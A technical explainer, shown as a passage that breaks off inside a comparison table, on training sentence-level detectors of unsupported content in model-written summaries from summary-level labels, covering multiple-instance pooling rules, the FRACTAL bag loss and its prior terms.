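# Training detectors of unsupported content from summary-level labels: multiple-instance losses, prior terms and the right unit to label

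## Summaries as bags of sentences

Language models that summarise documents or answer questions from retrieved passages sometimes write statements that the source text does not support. A detector of this unsupported content is a program that reads the source and the generated text and estimates which parts of the generated text lack support. People usually call the problem hallucination, but that word also covers plain errors of fact. Ideally, a detector would learn from texts in which a person had marked every sentence as supported or unsupported. Far more often, the data have only one label per text, which records whether there is an unsupported statement anywhere in it.

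Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is a family of methods for training a model to score individual items when the only labels are single labels on groups of items. Here, each summary is a group, called a bag, and its sentences are the items, called instances. Throughout, a label of 1 marks a supported summary, in which every sentence is supported, and 0 marks a flagged summary, in which at least one sentence is not. Many papers use the reverse coding, so their labels are converted here.

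### Unsupported is not the same as untrue

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is true but unsupported. A document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is unsupported because it contradicts the document. A summary can also be supported but false, if it repeats a mistake in its source.

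In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish support from factual correctness, treating a text as a set of claims to check against a reference. A text fails on support if the reference gives insufficient evidence for any one claim. It fails on factual correctness only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) is false. Insufficient evidence is the weaker condition, since a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. The two criteria agree on most answers but disagree when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference omits.

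That corner case matters a good deal in practice. Valjakka and colleagues collected human verdicts of factual correctness on 900 answers to short questions and compared them with automatic labels. Some of the labels came from an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. When the model estimated whether the short reference answer implied the answer being checked, between 98.3% and 99.4% of its errors were false alarms. An entailment model cannot tell a true addition from a false one, because it compares the answer only with the reference. GPT-5.4, a much stronger labeller, raised 144 false alarms and missed no errors on 300 answers when its prompt asked about faithfulness to the reference. With a prompt about factual correctness, it raised 40 false alarms and missed 17 errors. Anyone who trains a detector on existing labels therefore needs to know whether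 those labels record factual correctness or faithfulness to a reference. In summarisation, as Valjakka and colleagues accept, labels are usually meant to record whether the source supports the content.

Unsupported content was once usually false as well. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported unsupported content in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. Most of it was additions to the source, and over 90% of those additions were also wrong. But pretrained models, the better ones at the time, had the highest share of true additions. If that tendency has continued, whether a claim is true is now a poorer guide to whether the source supports it than it was in 2020.

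### Why the labels sit on whole summaries

Checking every sentence against a long source is slow. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people judge the long summaries; 37 papers collected one judgement of the full text and 6 collected judgements of sentences or smaller pieces. Twenty papers described human evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive. For summaries of whole books, *FABLES* (2024) puts claim-by-claim annotation at about $200 to $250 and ten hours per book.

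The public datasets reflect these costs. According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), most earlier benchmarks label whole responses or sentences, or mark exact spans for only one task, and just two have human-marked spans across several tasks. One of the two is RAGTruth, which contains model-written summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) calls it the only span-level dataset with a labelled training portion. Its annotators agreed 91.8% of the time when judging whole responses, but only 78.8% of the time when marking spans.

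Finer labels are not necessarily noisier. When Krishna and colleagues replaced a single rating of a story summary with an average of verdicts on its clauses, the spread between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. Disagreements about single clauses partly cancel in an average, whereas agreement on spans requires two people to mark the same words. The main obstacle to fine labels is the number required. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) reports that the summarisation part of the benchmark HaluEval has 20,000 summaries with a mean of 3.59 sentences, so labelling it by sentence would take about 72,000 judgements.

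A detector that identifies which sentences are unsupported would let a reviewer of a clinical or legal summary go straight to the doubtful ones. It can also be more accurate. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) tested a score based on how much less probable a text becomes once its source is removed. Accuracy was measured by AUC-ROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random supported item above a random unsupported one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Computing the score for each sentence, instead of giving every sentence the score of its whole answer, raised AUC-ROC by 0.033 to 0.071 on three benchmarks. Verdicts on whole answers also improved when each answer was judged by its worst sentence instead of the average over its sentences. AUC-ROC rose from 0.736 to 0.814 on RAGTruth, but the improvement on the question-answering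 set RAGBench was not statistically significant.

Another reason to score individual sentences is to improve model training. *FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind system that learns to score sentences from labels on whole responses. It cites earlier studies in which feedback on separate segments or reasoning steps improved a language model more than feedback on its complete output, because the more specific feedback identifies the passages that need changing.

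### Minimum or average

To learn about sentences from a summary's label, a method needs a rule that connects the two. The MIL assumption is that a summary is supported if and only if all its sentences are. With yᵢ for the hidden label of sentence i in a summary of k sentences, the summary's label is

y = min(y₁, y₂, …, yₖ).

A single 0 among the sentences is enough to make y equal 0, however good the rest may be.

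The setting comes from drug design. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, wanted to predict which molecules bind to a target. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and a positive result meant that at least one shape fitted, but didn't show which. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) stated the same rule in terms of bags. In both papers a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, so its label is the maximum of the instance labels. For summaries, the positive instances are unsupported sentences. Swapping the 0s and 1s, so that 1 means supported, turns the maximum into the minimum above.

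Learning from label proportions (LLP) starts from a different rule, in which the bag's label is the average of the instance labels:

y = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k.

*A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) illustrates learning from label proportions (LLP) with coronavirus infection rates. A county publishes the share of its residents who are infected, and the model must make predictions about individuals. For a four-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the LLP label would be 0.75, while the multiple-instance learning (MIL) label would be 0. LLP labels carry more information because they give the number of unsupported sentences, while MIL labels show only whether there are any.

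The rule depends on the task. Makhija and colleagues use the minimum for summaries and mathematical solutions, where one bad sentence or step makes the whole text bad, and the maximum for retrieval, where a passage is relevant if any sentence in it contains the answer. They use the average for long answers to questions, where the only labels are preferences between two responses.

A summary's label is officially the minimum of its sentence labels, but annotators may not apply this definition. Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge the sentences of summaries from four benchmarks. On two benchmarks, the human verdicts correlated better with the average of those judgements than with their minimum for all five models; on the other two, this was true for three of the five. This means that some summaries labelled 1 contain a fault, which the MIL assumption rules out. The verdicts still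 aren't LLP labels, since a reviewer who passes a mostly sound summary records a 1 rather than a proportion such as 0.75.

### What a flagged summary leaves open

Suppose a reviewer flags a four-sentence summary as containing unsupported content. Each sentence is either supported or unsupported, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. The flag rules out only the one in which all four sentences are supported, leaving 15. If the reviewer had passed the summary, only that labelling would fit, so the verdict would have settled the label of every sentence.

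| Label on a four-sentence summary | Sentence labellings that fit |
|---|---|
| MIL: 1 (supported) | 1 |
| MIL: 0 (flagged) | 15 |
| LLP: 1 | 1 |
| LLP: 0.75 | 4 |
| LLP: 0.5 | 6 |
| LLP: 0.25 | 4 |
| LLP: 0 | 1 |

The ambiguity grows quickly with length, since a flagged summary of k sentences has 2ᵏ − 1 possible sentence labellings. A summary of eight sentences, roughly the average in the benchmark DiverSumm, has 255.

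Copying a summary's label onto each of its sentences is correct for supported summaries but can mislabel many sentences in flagged ones. In Bouke's test data, the 300 flagged responses from RAGTruth contained 534 unsupported sentences, an average of fewer than two each, while responses in the sample averaged seven sentences. If the flagged responses were of average length, copying would mislabel about three-quarters of their sentences. TofuEval's meeting summaries average fewer than three sentences, and copying would mislabel nearly half the sentences in the flagged ones.

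The model's own scores only partly narrow down which sentences are unsupported. If the four scores are treated as independent probabilities, the chance that all four sentences are supported is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95 ≈ 0.41, which leaves 0.59 for the 15 labellings with at least one unsupported sentence. The most likely of these, in which only the third sentence is unsupported, accounts for 46% of that 0.59. Given the reviewer's flag, each sentence's chance of being unsupported grows by the same factor, 1/0.59 or about 1.7: from 0.10 to 0.17 for the first sentence, 0.20 to 0.34 for the second, 0.40 to 0.68 for the third and 0.05 to about 0.08 for the fourth. The flag therefore doesn't change which sentences are most likely to be unsupported.

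A flag on one summary cannot correct a model that suspects the wrong sentence in it, so the correction has to come from comparing summaries. Dietterich and colleagues describe a locksmith who must work out what shape of key opens a storeroom from whole key rings, without knowing which key on each ring fits. Rings from people who cannot open the door also help, because none of their keys fit. Supported summaries help in the same way, because every sentence in them is known to be supported. A type of sentence that keeps appearing in flagged summaries and never in supported ones becomes suspect.

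### Three ways to train a sentence scorer

A sentence scorer usually begins with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Makhija and colleagues take embeddings from an existing encoder, Sentence-T5 Large, and train a small network of 73,728 weights on top to produce the scores. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between a sentence and its source is easy to compute and needs no labels, but it is only a crude hint about support, since a sentence with the wrong date can stay very close to the passage it misreports. An entailment model can provide a more direct hint, but this requires running a second and often much larger model.

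Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, here cross-entropy, which grows as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. For a label y and a score p, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. With natural logarithms, the fourth sentence's score of 0.95 in the running example gives a loss of 0.05 if the sentence is supported and 3.00 if it is not. The third sentence's score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51 if it is supported and 0.92 if it is not.

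*FRACTAL* compares three set-ups, which differ in what this loss applies to. Training on sentence labels requires the most annotation. If an annotator has marked only the third sentence as unsupported, the loss has a separate term for each of the four scores, pushing the third towards unsupported and the others towards supported. For AquaMuSe, one of the two summarisation datasets in *FRACTAL*, this set-up requires about 13,500 sentence labels, compared with about 3,000 labels for summary-level training.

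A response-level model avoids that penalty by taking the whole summary as a single input. During training, it gives the four sentences one score and computes one loss against the label 0. It receives sentences one at a time only after training. This change of input is its weakness, and Makhija and colleagues find that a model trained on paragraphs does not generalise well to single sentences.

Training on bags lets the model take single sentences as input while using labels for whole summaries. The model scores each sentence separately, a pooling function such as the minimum combines the scores into one, and the bag loss compares that score with the summary's label. In the running example the minimum is 0.6, the label is 0 and the loss is 0.92. The pooling function also determines which sentences' scores are corrected during training.

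All three are tested on sentences, often by AUC-ROC, because the purpose is to find the faulty sentence. If only the third sentence in the running example is unsupported, the AUC-ROC is a perfect 1, because the other three sentences all score higher. If only the second is unsupported, two of the three supported sentences score higher than it does, and the AUC-ROC falls to 0.67. AUC-ROC measures only ranking, so even in the first case, a user who flagged only sentences scored below 0.5 would miss the third one.

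However, a low bag loss does not guarantee that the model ranks sentences well. Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, observe that most MIL methods define their loss only on bags and therefore tend to do poorly on single instances. The running example shows how this can happen even when a single label is enough for each sentence. Suppose only the third sentence is unsupported, but training drives the fourth sentence's score to 0 and the other three to 1. The minimum is 0, so the bag loss is zero, even though the model has scored the third sentence as supported and the fourth as unsupported.

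## The bag loss in FRACTAL, trained on summary labels alone

To test whether summary labels can teach a model to find unsupported sentences, researchers need summaries that also have sentence labels. Makhija and colleagues made theirs by damaging good summaries, so they knew which sentences they had changed.

The good summaries are the reference summaries of two public datasets. WikiCatSum contains Wikipedia-style opening sections with their source documents, and FRACTAL uses the sections about films and animals. AquaMuSe contains summaries that answer a question from several documents. Makhija and colleagues count every sentence of a reference summary as supported and don't filter out errors already in the datasets.

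FRACTAL alters summaries in one of two ways. In sentence replacement, PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrites randomly chosen sentences using the preceding text. In word replacement, some proper nouns, numbers and verbs are blanked out, and BERT, an older language model, fills the gaps. Every altered sentence gets the label 0, untouched sentences keep the label 1, and the whole summary is flagged. For example, one WikiCatSum entry describes a moth, the gold spangle, in seven sentences. Sentence replacement changed two of them, and one of the new sentences places the species in the north of Britain. Word replacement changed all seven, placing the moth in western North America and changing its wingspan from 42–50 mm to 16–25 mm.

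This procedure takes little effort, but PaLM 2 writes its substitutes without access to the source, and nobody checks whether the source supports them. A detector might also learn to spot traces of the editing. The procedure gives about 45,000 training summaries with 209,000 sentences from WikiCatSum, far more than from AquaMuSe. Bags in both datasets average between four and five sentences.

The small scoring network receives the Sentence-T5 embedding of one sentence together with an embedding of the source and, for AquaMuSe, of the question. When a source exceeds 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Makhija and colleagues cut it into passages of 1,000 tokens, encode each passage and combine the results in a weighted sum with learned weights. The network therefore compares each sentence with a single vector for the whole source, which probably makes it hard to check a specific date or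 number. It also scores each sentence without its neighbours.

### The formula and two pooling functions

Suppose that a training set has N summaries. Summary B has the label y_B, its sentences have the scores p₁, …, pₖ, and a pooling function turns those scores into one score p_B. The bag loss is the average cross-entropy over summaries:

L_bag = −(1/N) Σ_B [ y_B log p_B + (1 − y_B) log(1 − p_B) ].

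FRACTAL sets p_B = min(p₁, …, pₖ). The standard alternative is the product, p_B = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, which is the probability that every sentence is supported if the scores are independent.

Both rules can fit the same labels, but they train the network differently. Training calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with each output of the network, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A network normally produces a raw number for each sentence and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. The table gives the gradient on each raw number for the four-sentence running example. Training lowers a sentence's score if the gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative.

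| Sentence score | Minimum, flagged | Product, flagged | Minimum, supported | Product, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.05 |
| **Pooled score** | 0.600 | 0.410 | 0.600 | 0.410 |
| **Loss** | 0.916 | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.891 |

When a reviewer has flagged the summary, the minimum puts the whole correction on the third sentence, while the product spreads a smaller correction over all four in proportion to each one's current chance of being unsupported. With the product, the gradient for each sentence equals the amount by which the flag raises that chance, from 0.40 to 0.68 for the third sentence. Training with the product therefore amounts to using the raised chance, which is the best available guess about each sentence, as that sentence's label.

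The product and the minimum differ more when the summary is supported. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the product loss splits into one ordinary loss per sentence: 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.51 + 0.05 = 0.89. The model would get the same loss if an annotator had marked each of the four sentences as supported. With the minimum, only the third sentence produces a gradient, and the other three labels go unused even though they follow from the reviewer's verdict. This waste is partly temporary, because the second sentence becomes the lowest once the third sentence's score passes 0.8. The same network also scores every sentence, so each correction shifts the scores of similar sentences.

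### How the minimum locks on to a sentence

In a flagged summary, by contrast, lowering the third sentence's score makes it the minimum by a wider margin, so the next correction falls on it again. If the second sentence is the unsupported one, it never receives a gradient from this summary, while the third sentence's score and the loss both fall towards 0. In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, Makhija and colleagues note that the TensorFlow function they use for the minimum has a non-zero gradient only at the lowest value.

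Supported summaries can correct the mistake only if they contain sentences like the third one and those sentences score lowest in their summaries. The result may depend heavily on which sentences score lowest when training starts.

A second problem arises when a summary has several unsupported sentences, such as the seven in the word-replaced moth entry. Once one of them scores near 0, the loss is almost zero and the other six produce no more training signal, except through their resemblance to that sentence.

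Research on sound recordings shows a trade-off between the maximum and the average. The task has the same structure: a label lists the sounds that occur somewhere in a recording, and the model must find when they occur. The maximum is the matching rule because the label marks presence. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained one network with five rules on about 50,000 ten-second clips. With the maximum, the network found only 27.7% of the one-second segments that contained a target sound, and 49.0% of its detections were correct. With the average, it found 48.5%, but only 36.0% of its detections were correct. Training with the average raises the scores of every part of a positive recording, including the silent parts.

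The product avoids locking on, but many small doubts can add up to a flag. The sound literature knows this rule as noisy-or. If qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ is the chance that sentence i is unsupported, noisy-or gives the chance that at least one sentence is:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₖ).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the product of the pᵢ. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) describes a recording of 130 frames in which a speech sound had a probability of around 0.02 in every frame. The rule, called noisy-or, combined these into a probability of 0.93 that the sound was present, so the network was nearly correct about the recording without having located the sound. A speech recogniser trained only on which sounds each utterance contained had an error rate of about 41% with the maximum and above 90% with noisy-or.

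Part of that failure comes from the length of the bags and from neighbouring frames being nearly identical. Summaries are far shorter. If each of four sentences scores 0.9, the product is 0.66 and a flagged summary has a loss of 1.07, which is large enough to correct the scores substantially. With twenty sentences at 0.9, the product is 0.12 and the loss is only 0.13, even though each sentence is still scored as probably supported. The problem should therefore be mild for FRACTAL's bags of four or five sentences and serious for a report of several pages.

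### Softer versions of the minimum

Between these two rules lie several that approximate the minimum but give every sentence some gradient. One is log-sum-exp, which *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) traces to work by Ramon and De Raedt in 2000. Written for a minimum, it is

p_B = −(1/r) log[ (e^(−r p₁) + … + e^(−r pₖ)) / k ],

where r sets the sharpness. In the running example, r = 5 gives a pooled score of 0.76, and the third sentence accounts for 57% of its sensitivity to the four scores. With r = 20 the pooled score is 0.67 and the share 98%, close to the plain minimum.

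The generalised mean does a similar job with powers. Applied to the chances of being unsupported, it is

p_B = 1 − [ (q₁^r + … + qₖ^r) / k ]^(1/r).

At r = 1 this is the ordinary average, 0.81 in the example. At r = 5 it is 0.69, and as r grows it approaches the minimum of 0.6.

When a flagged summary has only one unsupported sentence, a soft rule also lowers the scores of the supported sentences, and the model depends on supported summaries to raise them again. A suitable compromise can still improve results. The best of the five rules in the sound experiment by Wang and colleagues weights each frame by its own score. In a recording that contains the sound, it raises the scores of frames that are above half the pooled value and lowers the rest. It found 42.0% of the segments, and 45.6% of its detections were right. Its F1, the harmonic mean of those two percentages, was 43.7, against 35.4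 for the maximum and 41.3 for the average.

### Results without prior terms

On AquaMuSe, the bag loss outperforms the response-level model, which learns from the same labels but takes whole summaries as input. Makhija and colleagues report AUC-ROCs of 0.747 and 0.695, respectively. The standard deviations over ten training runs were 0.007 and 0.009, so the gap is much larger than the variation between runs.

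The bag loss also scores higher on the other datasets where both results exist: 0.662 against 0.582 for finding sentences that answer a question, 0.562 against 0.537 for faulty steps in mathematical solutions, and 0.511 against 0.491 for irrelevant sentences in long answers. The first two gaps are less certain because at least one model's scores varied widely between runs.

In a separate set of results on the question-answering data, the response-level model and the bag-loss model were about equally good at judging whole passages, the task the labels describe, with AUC-ROC of 0.681 and 0.678. Scoring sentences separately during training, as the bag-loss model does, raised AUC-ROC on single sentences, the task that matters here, from 0.583 to 0.661.

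Even so, 0.747 is a modest result, because an existing entailment model with 11 billion weights reached 0.793 on AquaMuSe without training on its summary labels.

On WikiCatSum the bag loss does slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC-ROC of 0.478, although the training set has fifteen times as many summaries as AquaMuSe's. Makhija and colleagues give no response-level result for this dataset. The bag loss scores 0.829 on area under the precision–recall curve, but this is weak evidence that it works. A random ranking's score on this measure equals the share of supported sentences, and most sentences in the test set are supported. Plain cosine similarity also scores 0.829, despite an AUC-ROC of only 0.408.

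The obvious suspect is the pooling function, and Makhija and colleagues tested three on WikiCatSum.

| Pooling function | AUC-ROC on WikiCatSum, bag loss only |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.449 |
| Generalised mean | 0.463 |
| Minimum | 0.478 |

FRACTAL concludes that the minimum is best. The order is the same with prior terms, which add hints from outside the labels, but the evidence is weak. The three results span 0.029, while the bag loss with the minimum had a standard deviation of 0.065 between runs. The ablation has no error bars, and its figures are identical in the 2024 version, where results came from three runs.

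All three rules score below 0.5, which locking on cannot fully explain, because the product doesn't lock on in the same way. The product also trains on every sentence of every supported summary as if an annotator had labelled it, and still does no better than chance.

### Changing the share of supported summaries

In the main WikiCatSum experiment, half the training summaries are supported. Makhija and colleagues also trained models with shares from 30% to 70%.

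| Supported summaries in training | Bag loss, AUC-ROC | Standard deviation | Sentence labels, AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.605 | 0.011 | 0.735 |
| 40% | 0.569 | 0.017 | 0.759 |
| 50% | 0.478 | 0.065 | 0.831 |
| 60% | 0.617 | 0.021 | 0.784 |
| 70% | 0.563 | 0.019 | 0.721 |

The bag loss does worst when the mixture of supported and flagged summaries is balanced at 50%, and best at 60%. The model trained on sentence labels does best at 50%. A balanced mixture ought to help because supported summaries provide sentence labels that are certain, while flagged summaries provide the only examples of unsupported sentences.

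Chance alone is unlikely to explain the low result at 50%. If that figure is an average of ten runs, its standard error is about 0.02, and it is 0.085 below the next lowest result. The standard deviation is more informative because it is at least three times as large at 50% as at any other share. Some runs may have learned to pick out altered sentences and others intact ones, which would produce both a low average and a wide spread. This fits the way the minimum works, but the mechanism doesn't make it more likely at 50% than at 40% or 60%.

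The 50% row may also come from a different experiment. Its figures match the main results, including those for sentence labels, and its model with prior terms uses different weights from the models in the other four rows. If Makhija and colleagues ran the other shares later, with different learning rates or batch sizes, the dip could reflect those settings more than the class balance. Rerunning all five shares with identical settings would show whether it does.

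A third possibility is that the network learns a backwards ranking early in training on WikiCatSum. Cosine similarity has an AUC-ROC of 0.408 there, which means that altered sentences tend to be closer to the source than intact ones. On AquaMuSe it has 0.632, so intact sentences tend to be closer. A network that takes embeddings as input could easily start by learning something close to similarity, and on WikiCatSum the bag loss might then reinforce the wrong ranking. The embeddings do contain better information, since the same network reaches 0.831 with sentence labels.

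None of this explains the zigzag in the other four rows, where the result drops going from 30% to 40% and again from 60% to 70%. FRACTAL gives no summary-level results for WikiCatSum, which would help narrow down the cause, so it is unclear whether the model failed to learn the summary labels or learned them but flagged the wrong sentences. The first would be an optimisation failure, which a better learning rate or a larger network might fix. The second would come from the ambiguity of flagged summaries, which more training on the same loss would not remove.

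### Learnable credit assignment

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer answer to the pooling problem, from work on mathematical reasoning. It trains a model to find the first wrong step in a solution, using only whether the final answer was right. It treats a solution as a bag that is correct only if all its steps are, the same minimum rule as for summaries. Each instance is the solution up to a given step, rather than the step alone, and counts as wrong if an error has occurred by that point.

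Their first attempt used the plain minimum (a maximum in their coding, where 1 marks an error), and it failed. The last instance contains the entire solution, so the model can get every bag label right by judging that instance alone. Performance improved at first during training, then collapsed. By the end, the model gave every step of a faulty solution an error probability near zero until the last step, where the probability jumped. A summary checker that reads all the preceding sentences could collapse in the same way, but FRACTAL's scorer cannot, because it takes only one sentence of the summary at a time.

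The replacement is a weighted average in which more suspicious steps count for more. Let qₜ be the probability that the solution has gone wrong by step t. Then

q_B = w₁q₁ + … + wₖqₖ, with wₜ = e^(qₜ/α) / (e^(q₁/α) + … + e^(qₖ/α)).

The temperature α controls how concentrated the weights are. A value near 0 gives the minimum rule, and a very large value gives the plain average. The four summary sentences have chances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05 of being unsupported, so the third sentence has a weight of 0.57 at α = 0.2 and 0.31 at α = 1.

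*Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) had already analysed this kind of weighted average without a temperature and shown that it approaches plain averaging as bags grow. With α fixed at 1, a single certain error among twenty steps gets a weight of at most 0.125. Lowering α concentrates more weight on that error.

Jia and colleagues' second change addresses locking on directly by treating the weights as constants when computing gradients. The weights depend on the scores, so an ordinary gradient includes both the direct effect of changing a score and the effect of the resulting shift in weights. In a flagged bag, the second effect strengthens the push on whichever sentence already looks worst. With α = 0.2 in the running example, it would raise the pooled score's sensitivity to the third sentence from 0.57 to 0.89 and reduce its sensitivity to the first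 from 0.13 to 0.01. Sensitivity to the fourth sentence would become slightly negative, so training on a flag would make the model more confident that this sentence is supported. In a controlled comparison, the change raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

FRACTAL also proves that the pooled loss can identify individual labels. Scoring any one sentence of a flagged summary as 0 and the rest as 1 satisfies the plain minimum. With the weighted average at α = 0.2, such scores on four sentences leave a loss of 0.02, which falls further as the model marks more sentences as unsupported. Supported summaries counteract this, because marking a sentence that also occurs in them as unsupported raises the loss there. The proof requires that no group of supported sentences be more than some fixed number of times as common in flagged summaries as in supported ones. If that holds and α is small enough,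 the true labels are the only minimum of the expected loss. This result applies to the best possible model on unlimited data and doesn't guarantee that training will find that model.

The main test was ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the model finds the exact first error in a faulty solution, and how often it accepts an error-free one. Jia and colleagues trained on 445,000 solutions with final-answer labels and compared their method with five others that also use no human step labels. With a 7-billion-weight language model, their method reached an average F1 of 40.2, and the best competitor reached 38.1. With a 3-billion-weight model, the figures were 37.6 and 30.9. They chose α = 1 using one of the benchmark's four parts, which could have inflated the result, but their method also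 leads on the average of the other three. With the larger model, it trails at least one competitor on each of the two hardest parts.

A smaller experiment tested the pooling function on its own, using 30,000 solutions, half of them faulty, with bag labels derived from human step labels. With α = 0.2, the weighted average beat plain averaging and three rules that pool embeddings or learn separate attention weights, and it came close to a model trained on the step labels themselves. The plain minimum was not tested here, so the evidence against it comes from the earlier collapse. The best temperature depends on the data. On reasoning problems from 14 fields, including law and chemistry, Jia and colleagues chose α = 0.03 and reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 with step labels.

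These results come much closer to sentence-level training than FRACTAL's bag loss did on WikiCatSum, but the two methods differ in more than pooling. Jia and colleagues retrain a whole language model that reads the problem and all the preceding steps, while FRACTAL trains a small network on ready-made embeddings. Running Jia and colleagues' pooling function on FRACTAL's summaries with the same encoder would show how much of the gap pooling can close.

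## Similarity, correlation and entailment priors in the loss

Jia and colleagues changed how the scores combine. FRACTAL keeps the plain minimum and adds hints about individual sentences that cost no annotation. A point prior is a hint about one sentence's label, given as a number between 0 and 1. A pair prior, in the same range, estimates the chance that two sentences share a label. Each kind of hint adds a term to the loss:

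L = λ L_bag + λ₁ L_point + λ₂ L_pair, where λ + λ₁ + λ₂ = 1.

Makhija and colleagues set the weights by grid search, training a model at every combination of some fixed values and keeping the best one. The weights vary in steps of 0.1, which gives 66 combinations, and the search also covers five learning rates and various batch sizes. For both summarisation datasets, the best model used weights of 0.7 for the bag loss, 0.2 for the point term and 0.1 for the pair term.

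### The hints and the point term

The cosine prior rescales the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a sentence and its source:

h = (1 + cos) / 2.

The correlation prior does the same for two sentences, using Pearson's correlation r between their embeddings:

c = (1 + r) / 2.

Pearson's correlation is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's average, so the similarity and correlation priors measure much the same thing. The entailment prior is the score that an 11-billion-parameter entailment model gives a sentence, given the source. It is another point prior, with its own weight λ₃.

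The point term is the usual cross-entropy with the hint h in place of a label, averaged over sentences, and it is lowest when each sentence's score equals its hint. Because of the rescaling, any sentence with a positive cosine similarity gets a prior above 0.5, and a summary sentence rarely has a negative similarity to its source. The cosine prior therefore pulls almost every sentence towards "supported", some slightly more than others.

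Suppose the third sentence of the running example has a similarity of 0.7 with its source, and so a prior of 0.85. The point term alone would raise its score from 0.60 to 0.85. If a reviewer has flagged the summary, the bag loss pushes the score down much harder, partly because the point term is averaged over sentences and the bag loss over summaries. With a weight of 0.7 on the bag loss and 0.2 on the point term, and a score that can move freely, the two terms balance at about 0.06. The prior therefore does little to keep the lowest score up. It mainly affects the other three sentences, which get no gradient from the minimum and so move toward their own priors.

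The prior can also determine which sentence gets the lowest score. Early in training, it pulls each sentence's score towards a value based on its similarity to the source, so the model tends to flag the least similar sentence. This makes the model more likely to settle on an unsupported sentence if similarity correlates with support, and less likely if it doesn't.

### What the pair term rewards

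For two sentences with scores a and b, the published pair term is

|c − ab| × |c − (1 − a)(1 − b)|,

averaged over pairs. If the scores are independent, ab is the chance that both sentences are supported, and (1 − a)(1 − b) is the chance that neither is.

With hard labels of 0 and 1, the penalty has only two possible values. When the labels agree, one of the two products is 1 and the other is 0, so the penalty is c(1 − c). When they disagree, both products are 0 and the penalty is c². Agreement has the lower penalty whenever c is above 0.5, as it should, but the incentives are uneven. At c = 0.9, the penalty is 0.81 for disagreement and 0.09 for agreement, a difference of 0.72 in favor of giving two similar sentences the same label. At c = 0.1, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.09, so the incentive to give two dissimilar sentences different labels is only 0.08, a ninth as large. This second incentive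 peaks at 0.125, when c = 0.25, and disappears at c = 0.

Intermediate scores weaken the separation further, because the loss term is zero whenever either product equals c. At c = 0.9, this requires both scores to be at least 0.9 or both to be at most 0.1, so similar sentences get similar scores. At c = 0.1, two scores of 0.32 also make the term almost zero, although the model rates both sentences as probably unsupported. A more obvious design would compare c with ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), the total chance that the labels match, and would treat 0.9 and 0.1 symmetrically. Makhija and colleagues say only that they wanted a loss that is lowest when the predictions are consistent with the prior.

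Sentences from one summary share a subject and usually a style, so most of their pair priors are probably above 0.5. Makhija and colleagues didn't test how this affects training, so the following is reasoning from the formula. Suppose every pair in a four-sentence summary has a prior of 0.9. If one sentence is unsupported, three pairs agree and three disagree, and the pair term totals 2.70. If all four labels are the same, it totals 0.54. The pair term therefore raises the unsupported sentence's score towards the others and lowers theirs. If a reviewer flags the summary, the four sentences can't all be supported, so the pair term is lowest when all four are unsupported. That suits the moth entry in which word replacement altered all seven sentences, but it is wrong for a summary with a single fault.

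The formula also covers all pairs of training sentences, not just neighbours. A WikiCatSum batch of 1,024 summaries has about 4,750 sentences, so if the training code follows the formula, only about one pair in a thousand joins sentences from the same summary. Most of the pull on an altered sentence would then come from similar sentences in other summaries, such as those giving other moths' wingspans, and most of these are probably supported.

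In the 2024 preprint, Makhija and colleagues gave a different pair term, the cross-entropy between c and the product ab:

−[c log(ab) + (1 − c) log(1 − ab)].

This is low for a similar pair only if both sentences are supported, because ab is near 0 when either or both are unsupported. The table compares the two formulas at scores close to, but not exactly, 0 or 1.

| Scores of the two sentences | Published term, c = 0.9 | Published term, c = 0.1 | Preprint term, c = 0.9 | Preprint term, c = 0.1 |
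|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.33 | 2.11 |
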